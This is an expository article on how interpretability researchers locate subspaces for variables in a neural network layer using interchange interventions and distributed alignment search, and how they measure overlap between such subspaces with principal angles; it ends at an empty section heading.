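# Overlap and Orthogonality Between Subspaces for Different Variables in the Same Layer of a Neural Network

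## Variables, subspaces and swaps

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activation, which later layers use to compute the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for understandable algorithms in these numbers. They often find that a small part of one layer's activation encodes a single variable, such as the country a city belongs to or a number that a language model is about to add. When they overwrite that part, the model's answer changes as if the variable itself had changed.

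The same layer often carries two or more such quantities. The parts of the activation that carry them may be separate, partly overlapping, or identical. The amount of overlap matters to anyone who wants to edit one quantity without changing the other. Researchers also treat it as evidence about how the network stores information, though it is easier to make mistakes when using it this way.

### Activations as vectors

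If a layer produces d numbers, its activation is a vector h, a point in a d-dimensional activation space. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, the vector that researchers study most is the residual stream. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. Attention blocks move information between tokens, MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) work on each token alone, and both add their results to the vector already there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

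rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks.

Treating this sum as a kind of shared memory goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every block reads from it through one linear map and adds its result through another, and that result stays until a later block removes it. An attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap. Some newer architectures run several streams in parallel, but *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques still assume a single one.

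The "parts" are subspaces. A direction is a vector u of length one, and the dot product of u and h gives the amount of h that lies along u. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. If the columns of a d × k matrix R are directions at right angles to each other, they are called orthonormal, and RᵀR = I, the identity matrix. Then Rᵀh is a list of k coordinates, and R Rᵀh converts them back into a vector in the full space. This vector is the orthogonal projection of h onto the subspace spanned by the columns of R, which is the point of the subspace closest to h. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) writes the projection onto a subspace V as P_V, so P_V = R Rᵀ. The remainder, h − P_V h, is at right angles to everything in V. In three dimensions, projecting (3, 4, 5) onto the plane of the first two axes gives (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 5).

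Many matrices describe the same subspace. Multiplying R by any k × k rotation Q changes its columns but not the projection, because RQ(RQ)ᵀ = R Rᵀ. An experiment that finds a good R has therefore found a subspace, but the individual columns of R may not be meaningful.

### Why one neuron can serve several variables

A neuron is one coordinate of the activation. Researchers have known since the 1980s that one neuron can take part in representing several concepts (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*), so a quantity may not have neurons of its own.

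A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see how this happens. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built one that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so the hidden activation is

h = p · (0.94, 0.34) + q · (−0.34, 0.94)

and the network outputs True when the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. Both neurons depend on both inputs. Yet p has a direction of its own, (0.94, 0.34), and q has another.

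The residual stream gives a more general reason to distrust single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same, so the axes should be no different from other directions. In practice they do differ somewhat, which Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, the algorithm commonly used to train these models.

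Crowding makes overlap harder to avoid. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are only nearly at right angles. The one-layer transformer in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, while the dictionary that describes its MLP has 4,096 features. At most 256 directions in that stream can be mutually at right angles, so some of the features must overlap there.

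Neurons inside the MLP blocks have recently proved more useful for explaining model behavior than expected. The network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately there, which makes the axes special. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for small groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". But groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for a single layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. Subspaces can describe both the cases that small groups of neurons explain and those they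 don't, since the axes of any set of neurons span a subspace.

### A causal model with two intermediate variables

To claim that a subspace carries a variable, a researcher first needs a hypothesis about which variables the network computes. This hypothesis is a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. To intervene on the model, the researcher sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

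The standard example is a task known as hierarchical equality. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z). In words, the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- V₁ is True when w = x.
- V₂ is True when y = z.
- The output is True when V₁ = V₂.

Other algorithms give the same answers. One computes V₁ and leaves everything about y and z to the last step, and another keeps the identity of w and makes all the comparisons at the end. Correct answers on ordinary inputs don't show which algorithm a network uses, so the method relies on interventions.

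On the base input (A, A, B, C), V₁ is True and V₂ is False, so the answer is False. On the source input (C, A, B, B), V₁ is False and V₂ is True, and the answer is again False. If V₂ takes its value from the source while V₁ keeps its value from the base, both variables are True and the answer becomes True, which neither input produces by itself. A network behaves as the algorithm predicts if it also answers True when someone makes the corresponding change to its activation on the base input.

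However, moving V₁ instead would make both variables False, and the answer would again be True. The output from this pair therefore can't be used to tell which variable has moved. With the source (C, A, B, D), whose variables are both False, moving V₁ into the base changes the answer to True, while moving V₂ leaves it unchanged. A test of one variable needs many pairs of inputs, including pairs like this one.

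### The swap

An interchange intervention, or swap, carries out the corresponding operation inside the network. For a variable V and a candidate subspace with matrix R, it works as follows.

1. Run the network on the base input and record the activation h_base at the chosen layer (in a transformer, also at a chosen token).
2. Run it on the source input and record h_source at the same place.
3. Replace the base activation with h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base).
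4. Let the remaining layers run from h′ and read the output.
5. Compare this output with the one the high-level model gives when V takes its source value and everything else about the base stays as it was.

The formula subtracts the base activation from the source activation, projects the difference onto the subspace, and adds the result to the base. The new activation h′ therefore has the source's component within the subspace and the base's component orthogonal to it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same operation as rotating both activations, exchanging the chosen coordinates, and rotating back.

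The network for "p and q" shows why the choice of subspace matters. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is p = 1, q = 1, with activation (0.60, 1.28). Giving p its source value should change the output to True. Copying only the first neuron's value from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs False. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs True. An experimenter who swapped only single neurons would miss the variable p, even though the network contains it in a usable form.

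*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) applies this formula to Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months. The base question is which month comes two months after April, and the source question is which month comes six months after October. If the subspace carries only the starting month, the swap should make the model answer December, two months after October.

A single swap can succeed by chance, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy. On a task with two equally likely answers, chance IIA is about 0.5.

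Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find R for a variable. It keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts R until the outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher sets the number of dimensions k before this optimisation and usually tries several values.

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly, then searched it for the single variable "the first pair is equal". In the first layer, the best subspace from DAS reached an IIA of 0.99, against 0.64 for the best group of neighbouring neurons. They measured the DAS figure on the same data they had used to fit R, which inflates it somewhat. But DAS does not succeed with just any variable, since it reached at most 0.52 in that layer when they searched for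 the identity of the first object. By the third layer, no subspace they tried did better than about chance for the equality of the first pair.

### Two variables in one layer

In Llama's month calculations, Feucht and colleagues found an eight-dimensional subspace for the starting month and another for the number of months to add. Both are at the last token of the question, and both have an IIA above 95% just before the MLP block of layer 18. Right after that block, IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points, apparently because the model has begun to combine the two numbers. The high IIAs before the block do not determine how the two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. They may be orthogonal, meaning that every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. They may share some directions, or share none and still not be orthogonal. In principle, they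 could even be identical.

Subspaces for different variables need not be orthogonal, although it is easy to assume that they are. In *Distributed Alignment Search*, an introduction to the method (DAS), Laird (2024) reasons that the subspaces must be orthogonal because the variables are independent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) likewise presents DAS as a test of whether a learned transformation can divide the activation into orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable. When researchers fit several variables together inside one rotation, the subspaces are orthogonal by construction. In the "p and q" network, they are orthogonal because its designers chose a rotation for the weights.

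Independence alone does not require right angles. Suppose a network stores two numbers a and b as

h = a · (1, 0) + b · (0.8, 0.6)

Although the two directions are far from perpendicular, a and b can vary independently, and a later layer can recover both exactly. b is the second coordinate divided by 0.6, and a is the first coordinate minus 0.8b. The network has kept the variables separate, as a sum of one part for each.

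Variables can also interact when their subspaces are orthogonal. Suppose a network puts a on one axis, b on a second axis at right angles to the first, and their product ab on a third. No sum of an a-part and a b-part can reproduce the product. A swap along the axis for a would leave the old product in place, and any later layer that relied on the product would still use the old value.

Some tasks also need a signal that links the variables. If a text states that Ann lives in Paris and Bob in Rome, the network could keep people and cities in perfectly orthogonal subspaces and still have to record which city goes with which person. The angle between two subspaces describes only their geometry. Whether the network keeps the variables apart, stores their combination or links them with an extra signal depends on how the activation changes with their values.

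## Searching for several variables at once

A researcher who suspects that a layer represents two variables can run DAS once for each variable (a separate fit) or learn both subspaces within one rotation (a joint fit). Geiger and colleagues designed DAS with the joint fit in mind. The choice of fit affects what the researcher can later claim about overlap between the subspaces.

### One rotation, several blocks

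For a single variable, DAS learns a d × k matrix whose columns span one subspace. A joint fit for m variables learns a full d × d orthogonal matrix R, and the researcher cuts its columns into blocks:

R = [R₀ R₁ … Rₘ]

Block R₁ belongs to the first variable, R₂ to the second, and so on, while R₀ holds the directions left over. The blocks span subspaces Y₀ to Yₘ, which together make up the whole activation space:

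Y = Y₀ ⊕ Y₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Yₘ

The sign ⊕ means that every activation can be written in exactly one way as a sum of components, one from each subspace. The columns of R are orthogonal to each other, so the subspaces are too.

With such a split, an experimenter can run a swap with several sources. Writing Pⱼ = RⱼRⱼᵀ for the projection onto Yⱼ, the new activation is

h′ = P₀h_base + P₁h_source1 + … + Pₘh_sourceₘ

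Each variable takes its value from its own source, and the leftover block keeps its base value. To swap only some of the variables, the experimenter uses the base as the source for the rest. With one variable, P₀ = I − P₁, and the formula becomes the ordinary swap.

Geiger and colleagues trained R on a random mixture of swaps. Some moved one variable from one source, and others moved two variables together from two sources. For each example the high-level model supplies the correct answer, and the loss adds up the network's errors:

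loss(R) = Σ CE(network's output after the swap, high-level model's output after the same change)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing R, while the software keeps R orthogonal at every step.

As with a single variable, the researcher sets the block sizes before training. A block that is too small can't hold all the values of its variable, and one that is too large takes in directions that another variable needs. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since two variables in a layer of 1,024 dimensions allow more than half a million pairs of sizes.

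Researchers differ about what the leftover block contains. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes it as activity with no bearing on behaviour, which can be right only if the high-level model lists everything the network uses. If a researcher fits only "the first pair is equal", the leftover block must carry the second pair, or the network couldn't answer after a swap. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of decomposition, which splits a layer into a motion subspace, a colour subspace and a residual. Removing the motion subspace left accuracy at 0.51 on the motion task and 0.84 on the colour task. Removing the colour subspace left it at 0.85 on motion and 0.56 on colour. Removing the residual left both at about 0.72, so it held something that both tasks needed.

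### Undoing a 20-degree rotation

The two-neuron network for "p and q" shows a joint fit at its simplest. The matrix R that solves the problem rotates the activation back by the 20 degrees through which the weights turn the inputs:

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

The hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so the two rotations cancel exactly. Each variable gets a one-dimensional block, and no dimensions are left over.

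Now take the base input p = 0, q = 0, a first source p = 1, q = 0, and a second source p = 0, q = 1. Their hidden numbers add up to 0, 1.28 and 0.60. All three are below the threshold of 1.8, so the network answers False each time. Taking p from the first source and q from the second gives

h′ = (0.94, 0.34) + (−0.34, 0.94) = (0.60, 1.28)

which adds up to 1.88. The network answers True, as the high-level model predicts when both variables are 1.

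If an experimenter assigned p to the first neuron and q to the second, swapping the first neuron would give the predicted answer for fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source. The only failure would be the pair worked through earlier, with base p = 0, q = 1 and source p = 1, q = 1. The misaligned direction therefore has an IIA of 0.94, although it is 20 degrees away from the correct one. On a task with two answers, a subspace can have a high IIA even when it is noticeably misaligned.

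### Two equalities in a small network

Geiger and colleagues then applied the joint fit to a network with learned weights. They represented each of the four objects in the hierarchical equality task by a random vector of four numbers, which gave each of the network's three layers 16 units. They also trained a 32-unit version. They searched for V₁ ("the first pair is equal") and V₂ ("the second pair is equal") using 640,000 training examples of swaps.

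In layer 1 of the 16-unit network, with eight dimensions for each variable, the joint fit reached an IIA of 1.00. Two methods that used whole neurons scored lower. A brute-force search over windows of neighbouring neurons reached at most 0.60. The localist alignment, which reached 0.73, replaced the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of single neurons by repeatedly picking the largest entry in the matrix and striking out its row and column. The joint fit failed in the network's later layers, reaching at most 0.57 in layer 2 and 0.50 in layer 3. These figures are the best of three runs, again on the training swaps.

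A search for V₁ alone, with the same eight dimensions, reached only 0.90. This is odd, because two blocks of eight dimensions fill the 16-unit layer. Swapping V₁'s block leaves only V₂'s block from the base, and the correct answer is the same in both searches, so a rotation that passes the joint test should also pass the single test. If both searches used the same trained network, gradient descent most likely settled on a poorer rotation in the single search, so a gap of 0.10 between two fits can evidently arise from the search alone. Geiger and colleagues warn that the starting point matters, and they ran each search three times for that reason.

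### Negation and entailment in BERT

Their other experiment used BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 dimensions per token, which they trained on a set of sentence pairs called MoNLI. The two sentences in a pair differ in one word, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". A simple algorithm uses two variables, whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. It reverses the entailment if there is a negation.

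They searched the vector of a special token at the start of the input, which the model uses to compute its final answer. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the joint fit reached 1.00, while the localist alignment reached 0.51. The table compares the joint fits with searches for a single variable, V₁ for the equality network and lexical entailment for BERT.

| Network and layer | Dimensions per variable | IIA, both variables | IIA, one variable |
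|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, 16 units, layer 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Equality, 16 units, layer 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Equality, 32 units, layer 1 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| BERT, layer 7 | 256 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 256 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

In BERT, the joint fit never beats the single one, and in layers 7 and 11 it does clearly worse.

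### Looking inside a block with a second rotation

A perfect IIA for "entailment" does not show what the block contains. The block might hold one signal for whether the first word entails the second, or it might hold the two words themselves, with later layers computing the relation. A swap would succeed in either case, because moving both words into the base also moves their relation.

To tell these apart, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the block. They used it to look for a subspace half the size of the block that carried the identity of just one input. Such a subspace should exist if the block contains the separate inputs.

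The entailment block in layer 9 split in this way, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98 for the identity of a word. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" of two word identities. The equality block in the small network did not split. The second rotation reached an IIA of only 0.50 or 0.51 for the identity of the first object, which is chance. That network appears to compute in layer 1 whether the first pair is equal and to retain no usable information about the objects within that block, at least none that a linear subspace of half its size can pick out.

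The blocks in a joint fit depend on how the researcher divides the task, and the network may divide it differently. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, where they asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. One candidate pair of variables is the two lengths on a common scale. Another is the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. On a logarithmic scale, either pair is enough to compute the correct answer.

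They first checked which variables best predicted the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on metric lengths. Coarse versions of the two differences explained 84% of the variation, against 71% for coarse versions of the two lengths. When the lengths were nearly equal, the differences explained 75% and the lengths 3%. Swaps on subspaces for the two differences also shifted the models' answers in the intended direction more effectively than swaps on subspaces for the alternatives. A researcher who had tried only the two lengths would have fitted blocks to variables that the model hardly uses.

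### Why a joint fit cannot show overlap

If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are different blocks of one orthogonal matrix, then RᵢᵀRⱼ = 0, so the overlap between their subspaces is zero before and throughout training. The search method therefore imposes the right angle between the negation and entailment blocks in BERT.

An IIA of 1.00 in layer 9 still shows that BERT has a pair of orthogonal subspaces through which an experimenter can control the two variables on the tested inputs. Many networks might have no such pair. In the earlier example, a network stores a along (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart. A joint fit can't use both directions because its directions must be at right angles, so some of its swaps will carry the wrong mixture of a and b. This lowers IIA, but the measured angle remains exactly 90 degrees.

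A drop in IIA is hard to interpret, however. In layer 7 of BERT, IIA was 0.91 when Geiger and colleagues searched for entailment alone and 0.67 when they searched for entailment and negation jointly. The two variables may share directions in that layer. Alternatively, information about negation may not yet have reached the token they searched, in which case no block could carry it. A separate search for negation would have helped to decide between these explanations, but they did not report one. Blocks of the wrong size or an unlucky run of gradient descent can also lower the score.

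To find out whether two subspaces overlap, researchers have to fit them separately, with nothing in the search that pushes them apart. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) does this to test whether independent factors occupy orthogonal subspaces. It first identifies a subspace for each factor, for instance by varying one factor at a time, and then computes the overlap of each pair.

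Separate fits also suit variables that depend on each other. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. They learned a separate rotation for each hypothesis about what a layer contains. Up to layer 4, they found a 256-dimensional subspace for each number. In the same layers, another 256-dimensional subspace had a perfect IIA for the total X + Y + Z, although the model had not yet added anything. A swap that transfers all three numbers also transfers their total, just as transferring two words transfers their entailment. The subspace for the total therefore very likely shares directions with the one for X, an overlap that a joint fit would have ruled out in advance.

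When subspaces are fitted separately, nothing prevents the search for one variable from finding a closely related one instead. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Their models read an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and had to judge whether the claim was true, false or undetermined. The researchers learned a separate 64-dimensional subspace for each of three closely related variables: the polarity of the assumption (affirmative or negative), the polarity of the claim, and their relative polarity, which records whether the two agree.

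To check that the subspace for the claim's polarity carried that variable, they used several types of source. If only the assumption is flipped in the source, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, but it would reverse the answer if the subspace carried relative polarity instead. If both polarities are flipped, the swap should reverse the answer, but a relative-polarity subspace would leave it unchanged. They report the lowest IIA across all the controls; an average could have hidden a subspace that failed one of them completely. At the last token of the claim, the lowest IIA in Qwen3-8B was 88.1% for the claim's polarity and 70.2% for the assumption's polarity. In Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, the figures were 77.0% and 68.3%.

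### Learning the block sizes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the need to guess block sizes. Their method, Boundless DAS, orders the rotated coordinates from 1 to d and learns where each variable's block begins and ends. A hard boundary would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so they used a soft one. Coordinate i belongs to variable j with weight

Mⱼ(i) = σ((i − bⱼ)/β) · σ((bⱼ₊₁ − i)/β)

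Here bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁ are the learned boundaries, β is a temperature, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The swap mixes source and base in proportion to these weights. If a block runs from 100 to 300 and β is 10, coordinate 110 takes about 73% of its value from the source and the rest from the base. Wu and colleagues lowered β during training until nearly every weight was close to 0 or 1, then rounded the weights for the final test. The blocks are parts of one rotation, so they remain orthogonal.

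They tested the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions per token. The model had to output yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, for example between $1.30 and $8.55, and was correct 85% of the time. Searching for one variable, whether the price is above the lower limit, gave an IIA of up to 0.90. Searching for it together with a second variable, whether the price is below the upper limit, gave up to 0.86. High-level models built on the midpoint of the two limits, or on the pair of limits as a unit, reached only 0.70 and 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. In successful runs, each variable needed 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions.

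Wu and colleagues attribute the small drop from 0.90 to 0.86 to the greater difficulty of aligning several variables at once. They may be right, but the drop is not specific evidence that the variables share directions. For simplicity, they gave both blocks the same width, which could lower accuracy somewhat if one limit needs more dimensions than the other. The figures are also maxima over many layers and tokens, and over three runs.

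*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same multi-source formula with learned block sizes. A large learned size doesn't by itself show that a block controls the variable assigned to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two checkpoints of a language model for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. Boundless DAS selected a block of about half the 4,096 dimensions, but on 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the block produced the predicted answer only once for one checkpoint and eight times for the other.

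### Probes that can share axes

One rotation can fit several variables and still allow overlap if each variable can have its own coordinates from a common set. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) did this in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* with probes, which read information from activations without changing them.

They started from the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) approximates the distance between words i and j in a sentence's grammatical tree. Like any matrix, B can be factored as UDVᵀ, which applies a rotation Vᵀ, scales each axis by the factors in D, and then applies a second rotation U. The second rotation doesn't change lengths, so the probe can drop it and keep only Vᵀ and one scaling factor for each axis.

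Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one V for several tasks at once and gave each task its own scaling factors. A task uses an axis if its scaling factor for that axis is clearly above zero. The number of axes that two tasks both use measures their overlap. This count would be meaningless for separately trained probes, because each would have its own V, and the tenth axis of one would be unrelated to the tenth axis of another.

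They applied this to the larger version of BERT, which has 1,024 dimensions. In layer 16, the probe for distances in the grammatical tree used 126 axes, and the probe for distances in a hierarchy of word meanings, in which "car" stands above "taxi", used 131. These two probes shared no axes, when chance would give about 16. The probe for the distance between two words' positions used 70 axes and shared 23 with the grammar probe, when chance would give about 9. This makes sense, since words that are close together are often grammatically linked. The position and meaning probes shared 7 axes, about what chance would give.

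The separation between grammar and meaning was weaker in the first layer and almost disappeared in the last. Fitting all the tasks together lowered the average correlation with the true values only slightly, from 0.891 to 0.883. But the probes also assigned axes to randomly generated trees, including 262 axes for the distances. A probe may therefore select an axis whose information the network doesn't use, and only an intervention could show whether it does. The shared rotation also makes any two axes either identical or perpendicular, so the count can't reveal intermediate angles such as 37 degrees.

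*Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models* (2026) trains the representation itself to keep variables apart. It assigns a subspace to each variable and adds a penalty for similarity between the subspaces to the training loss. The penalty discourages overlap but does not rule it out, and the amount that remains depends partly on the weight the researcher gives the penalty.

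### Finding blocks without naming the variables

All these methods need a list of variables in advance. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) tried to divide a layer into subspaces using only its activations.

The first experiment used a toy network that had to represent 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20. At most one feature in each group was active at a time, and the groups varied independently. After training, features from the same group had overlapping directions, but every feature in one group was at right angles to every feature in the other. Features that never occur together can share directions with little interference, while features that often occur together would interfere with each other if they did. Nothing in the network's design required the right angles, so they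 are a finding about the network, unlike those in a joint fit.

Their method, neighbor distance minimization, looks for this kind of structure. It learns an orthogonal matrix, cuts the rotated activation into blocks, and measures how far each activation is from its nearest neighbour within each block. Training turns the matrix so as to make the average of these distances small:

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest neighbour of hₙ⁽ˢ⁾)

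where hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n in block s. To see why this works, imagine three dimensions in which one group of features occupies the horizontal plane and another the vertical axis. At most one feature of the first group is active at a time, so the activations projected onto the plane fall on a few lines and have close neighbours. A tilted plane would mix the groups, and the projected points would spread out.

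Huang and Hahn also describe this in terms of information. Rotating the activations doesn't change their total entropy (a measure of how spread out they are), so lowering the entropy inside the blocks also lowers the dependence between them. They start with many small blocks and merge any two whose shared information stays above a threshold. In the toy network, this recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

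For GPT-2 small, they used earlier findings about which information certain layers pass on, such as the previous word or the name of a sentence's subject. They swapped one block at a time between inputs that differed in this information and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best alternative, which grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features). Their method's scores ranged from 0.89 for the previous word to 0.50 for the subject's name, and they considered anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

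They also tried Qwen2.5-1.5B on texts that contradict facts the model learned in training, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answered from the text about 60% of the time and otherwise from what it had learned. Replacing one 256-dimensional block with its value from a text about an invented person made the model answer from the text every time. When they instead broke the link to the earlier statement, swapping the same block had no effect. A different block of 64 dimensions affected only the use of the text. The method thus found separate parts of one layer for the two sources of an answer without being told to look for them.

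The method assumes that the meaningful subspaces are orthogonal, and Huang and Hahn suggest this as one reason some of the small blocks had no clear interpretation. Their search also started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it would miss a variable that has only a few values and occupies one or two directions.

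## Measuring how far two subspaces overlap

Angles describe how far two separately fitted subspaces overlap. Two lines need one angle, two planes need two, and two 16-dimensional subspaces need sixteen. Most studies reduce these angles to a single score, but they use different scores, and the same pair of unrelated subspaces can get 0.004 on one and 0.12 on another. To interpret a result, a reader has to know which score the study used and what value chance alone would give.

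### Principal angles

Let A be a d × m matrix whose orthonormal columns span one subspace, and let B be a d × n matrix that does the same for the other. The entries of AᵀB are the dot products between the columns of A and the columns of B. The singular values of this matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its main directions, are the cosines of the principal angles:

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(AᵀB), for i = 1, …, min(m, n)

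The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest such angle among directions at right angles to the first pair. This continues until the smaller subspace has no directions left. As *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains, the number of zero angles is the number of dimensions the subspaces share, and the subspaces are orthogonal only if every angle is 90°.

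For an example in four dimensions, let A be the plane of the first two axes, and let B be the plane with basis vectors (0.71, 0.42, 0.57, 0) and (0.71, −0.42, −0.57, 0). The rows of AᵀB are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.42, −0.42). Multiplying AᵀB by its own transpose gives a matrix with the squared cosines, 1 and 0.36, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cosines are therefore 1 and 0.6, and the angles are 0° and 53°. The planes share the first axis, since adding B's two basis vectors gives a multiple of it. A researcher who compared the basis vectors one by one might miss this shared direction, because no entry of AᵀB is close to 1.

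Writing q for the smaller of m and n, the usual scores are:

- the mean cosine, (σ₁ + … + σ_q)/q
- the mean squared cosine, (σ₁² + … + σ_q²)/q
- the largest cosine, σ₁

The mean squared cosine is the average squared length of the projections when unit vectors picked at random from the smaller subspace are projected onto the larger one. It is easy to compute because the squared singular values of AᵀB have the same sum as its squared entries. In the example, this sum is 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 1.36, so the mean of the two squared cosines is 1.36 / 2 = 0.68.

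The table compares plane A with planes B, C and D. Plane C has basis vectors (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6), and plane D contains the first and third axes.

| Plane compared with A | Cosines | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1 |
| C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| D | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

B and C have the same mean cosine with A, even though B shares a direction with A and C doesn't. The largest cosine distinguishes B from C, but it is the same for B and D, even though the rest of D is orthogonal to A.

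*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses only the smallest principal angle to compare the subspaces for two quantities in image-recognition networks. In AlexNet, one of the subspaces is a line, so there is only one principal angle. In the other networks, both subspaces are planes, and the smallest angle is zero whether the planes share only one direction or are identical.

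### What chance alone would give

Suppose that B is a random subspace. Each of its columns is then a random unit vector. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry each of the d coordinates has the same expected square, so that expected square is 1/d. This holds along any direction, including the columns of A. The matrix AᵀB has mn entries, and the expected sum of the squared cosines is therefore

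E[σ₁² + … + σ_q²] = mn/d

Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the smaller dimension gives a mean squared cosine with expected value max(m, n)/d. For two 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the expected sum is 256/4,096 = 0.0625 and the expected mean is about 0.004.

The other scores have higher chance levels. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives the distribution of all the angles when the dimensions are large. If both subspaces have a small dimension k, the cosines range from 0 to about 2√(k/d), with a mean of about 0.85√(k/d). For 16 dimensions in 4,096, the mean cosine is about 0.05, and a formula in *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) gives a largest cosine of about 0.12. A score of 0.05 would therefore be at the chance level if it were a mean cosine, but about thirteen times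 the chance level if it were a mean squared cosine.

Simulations agree with these approximations. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) drew 300 pairs of random 11-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions and found an average mean cosine of 0.248, compared with 0.249 from the approximation. The values varied by only about 0.017. Because random subspaces in high dimensions overlap by nearly the same small amount, even a weak relation between two fitted subspaces will be easy to distinguish from chance.

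### Size, containment and uneven variance

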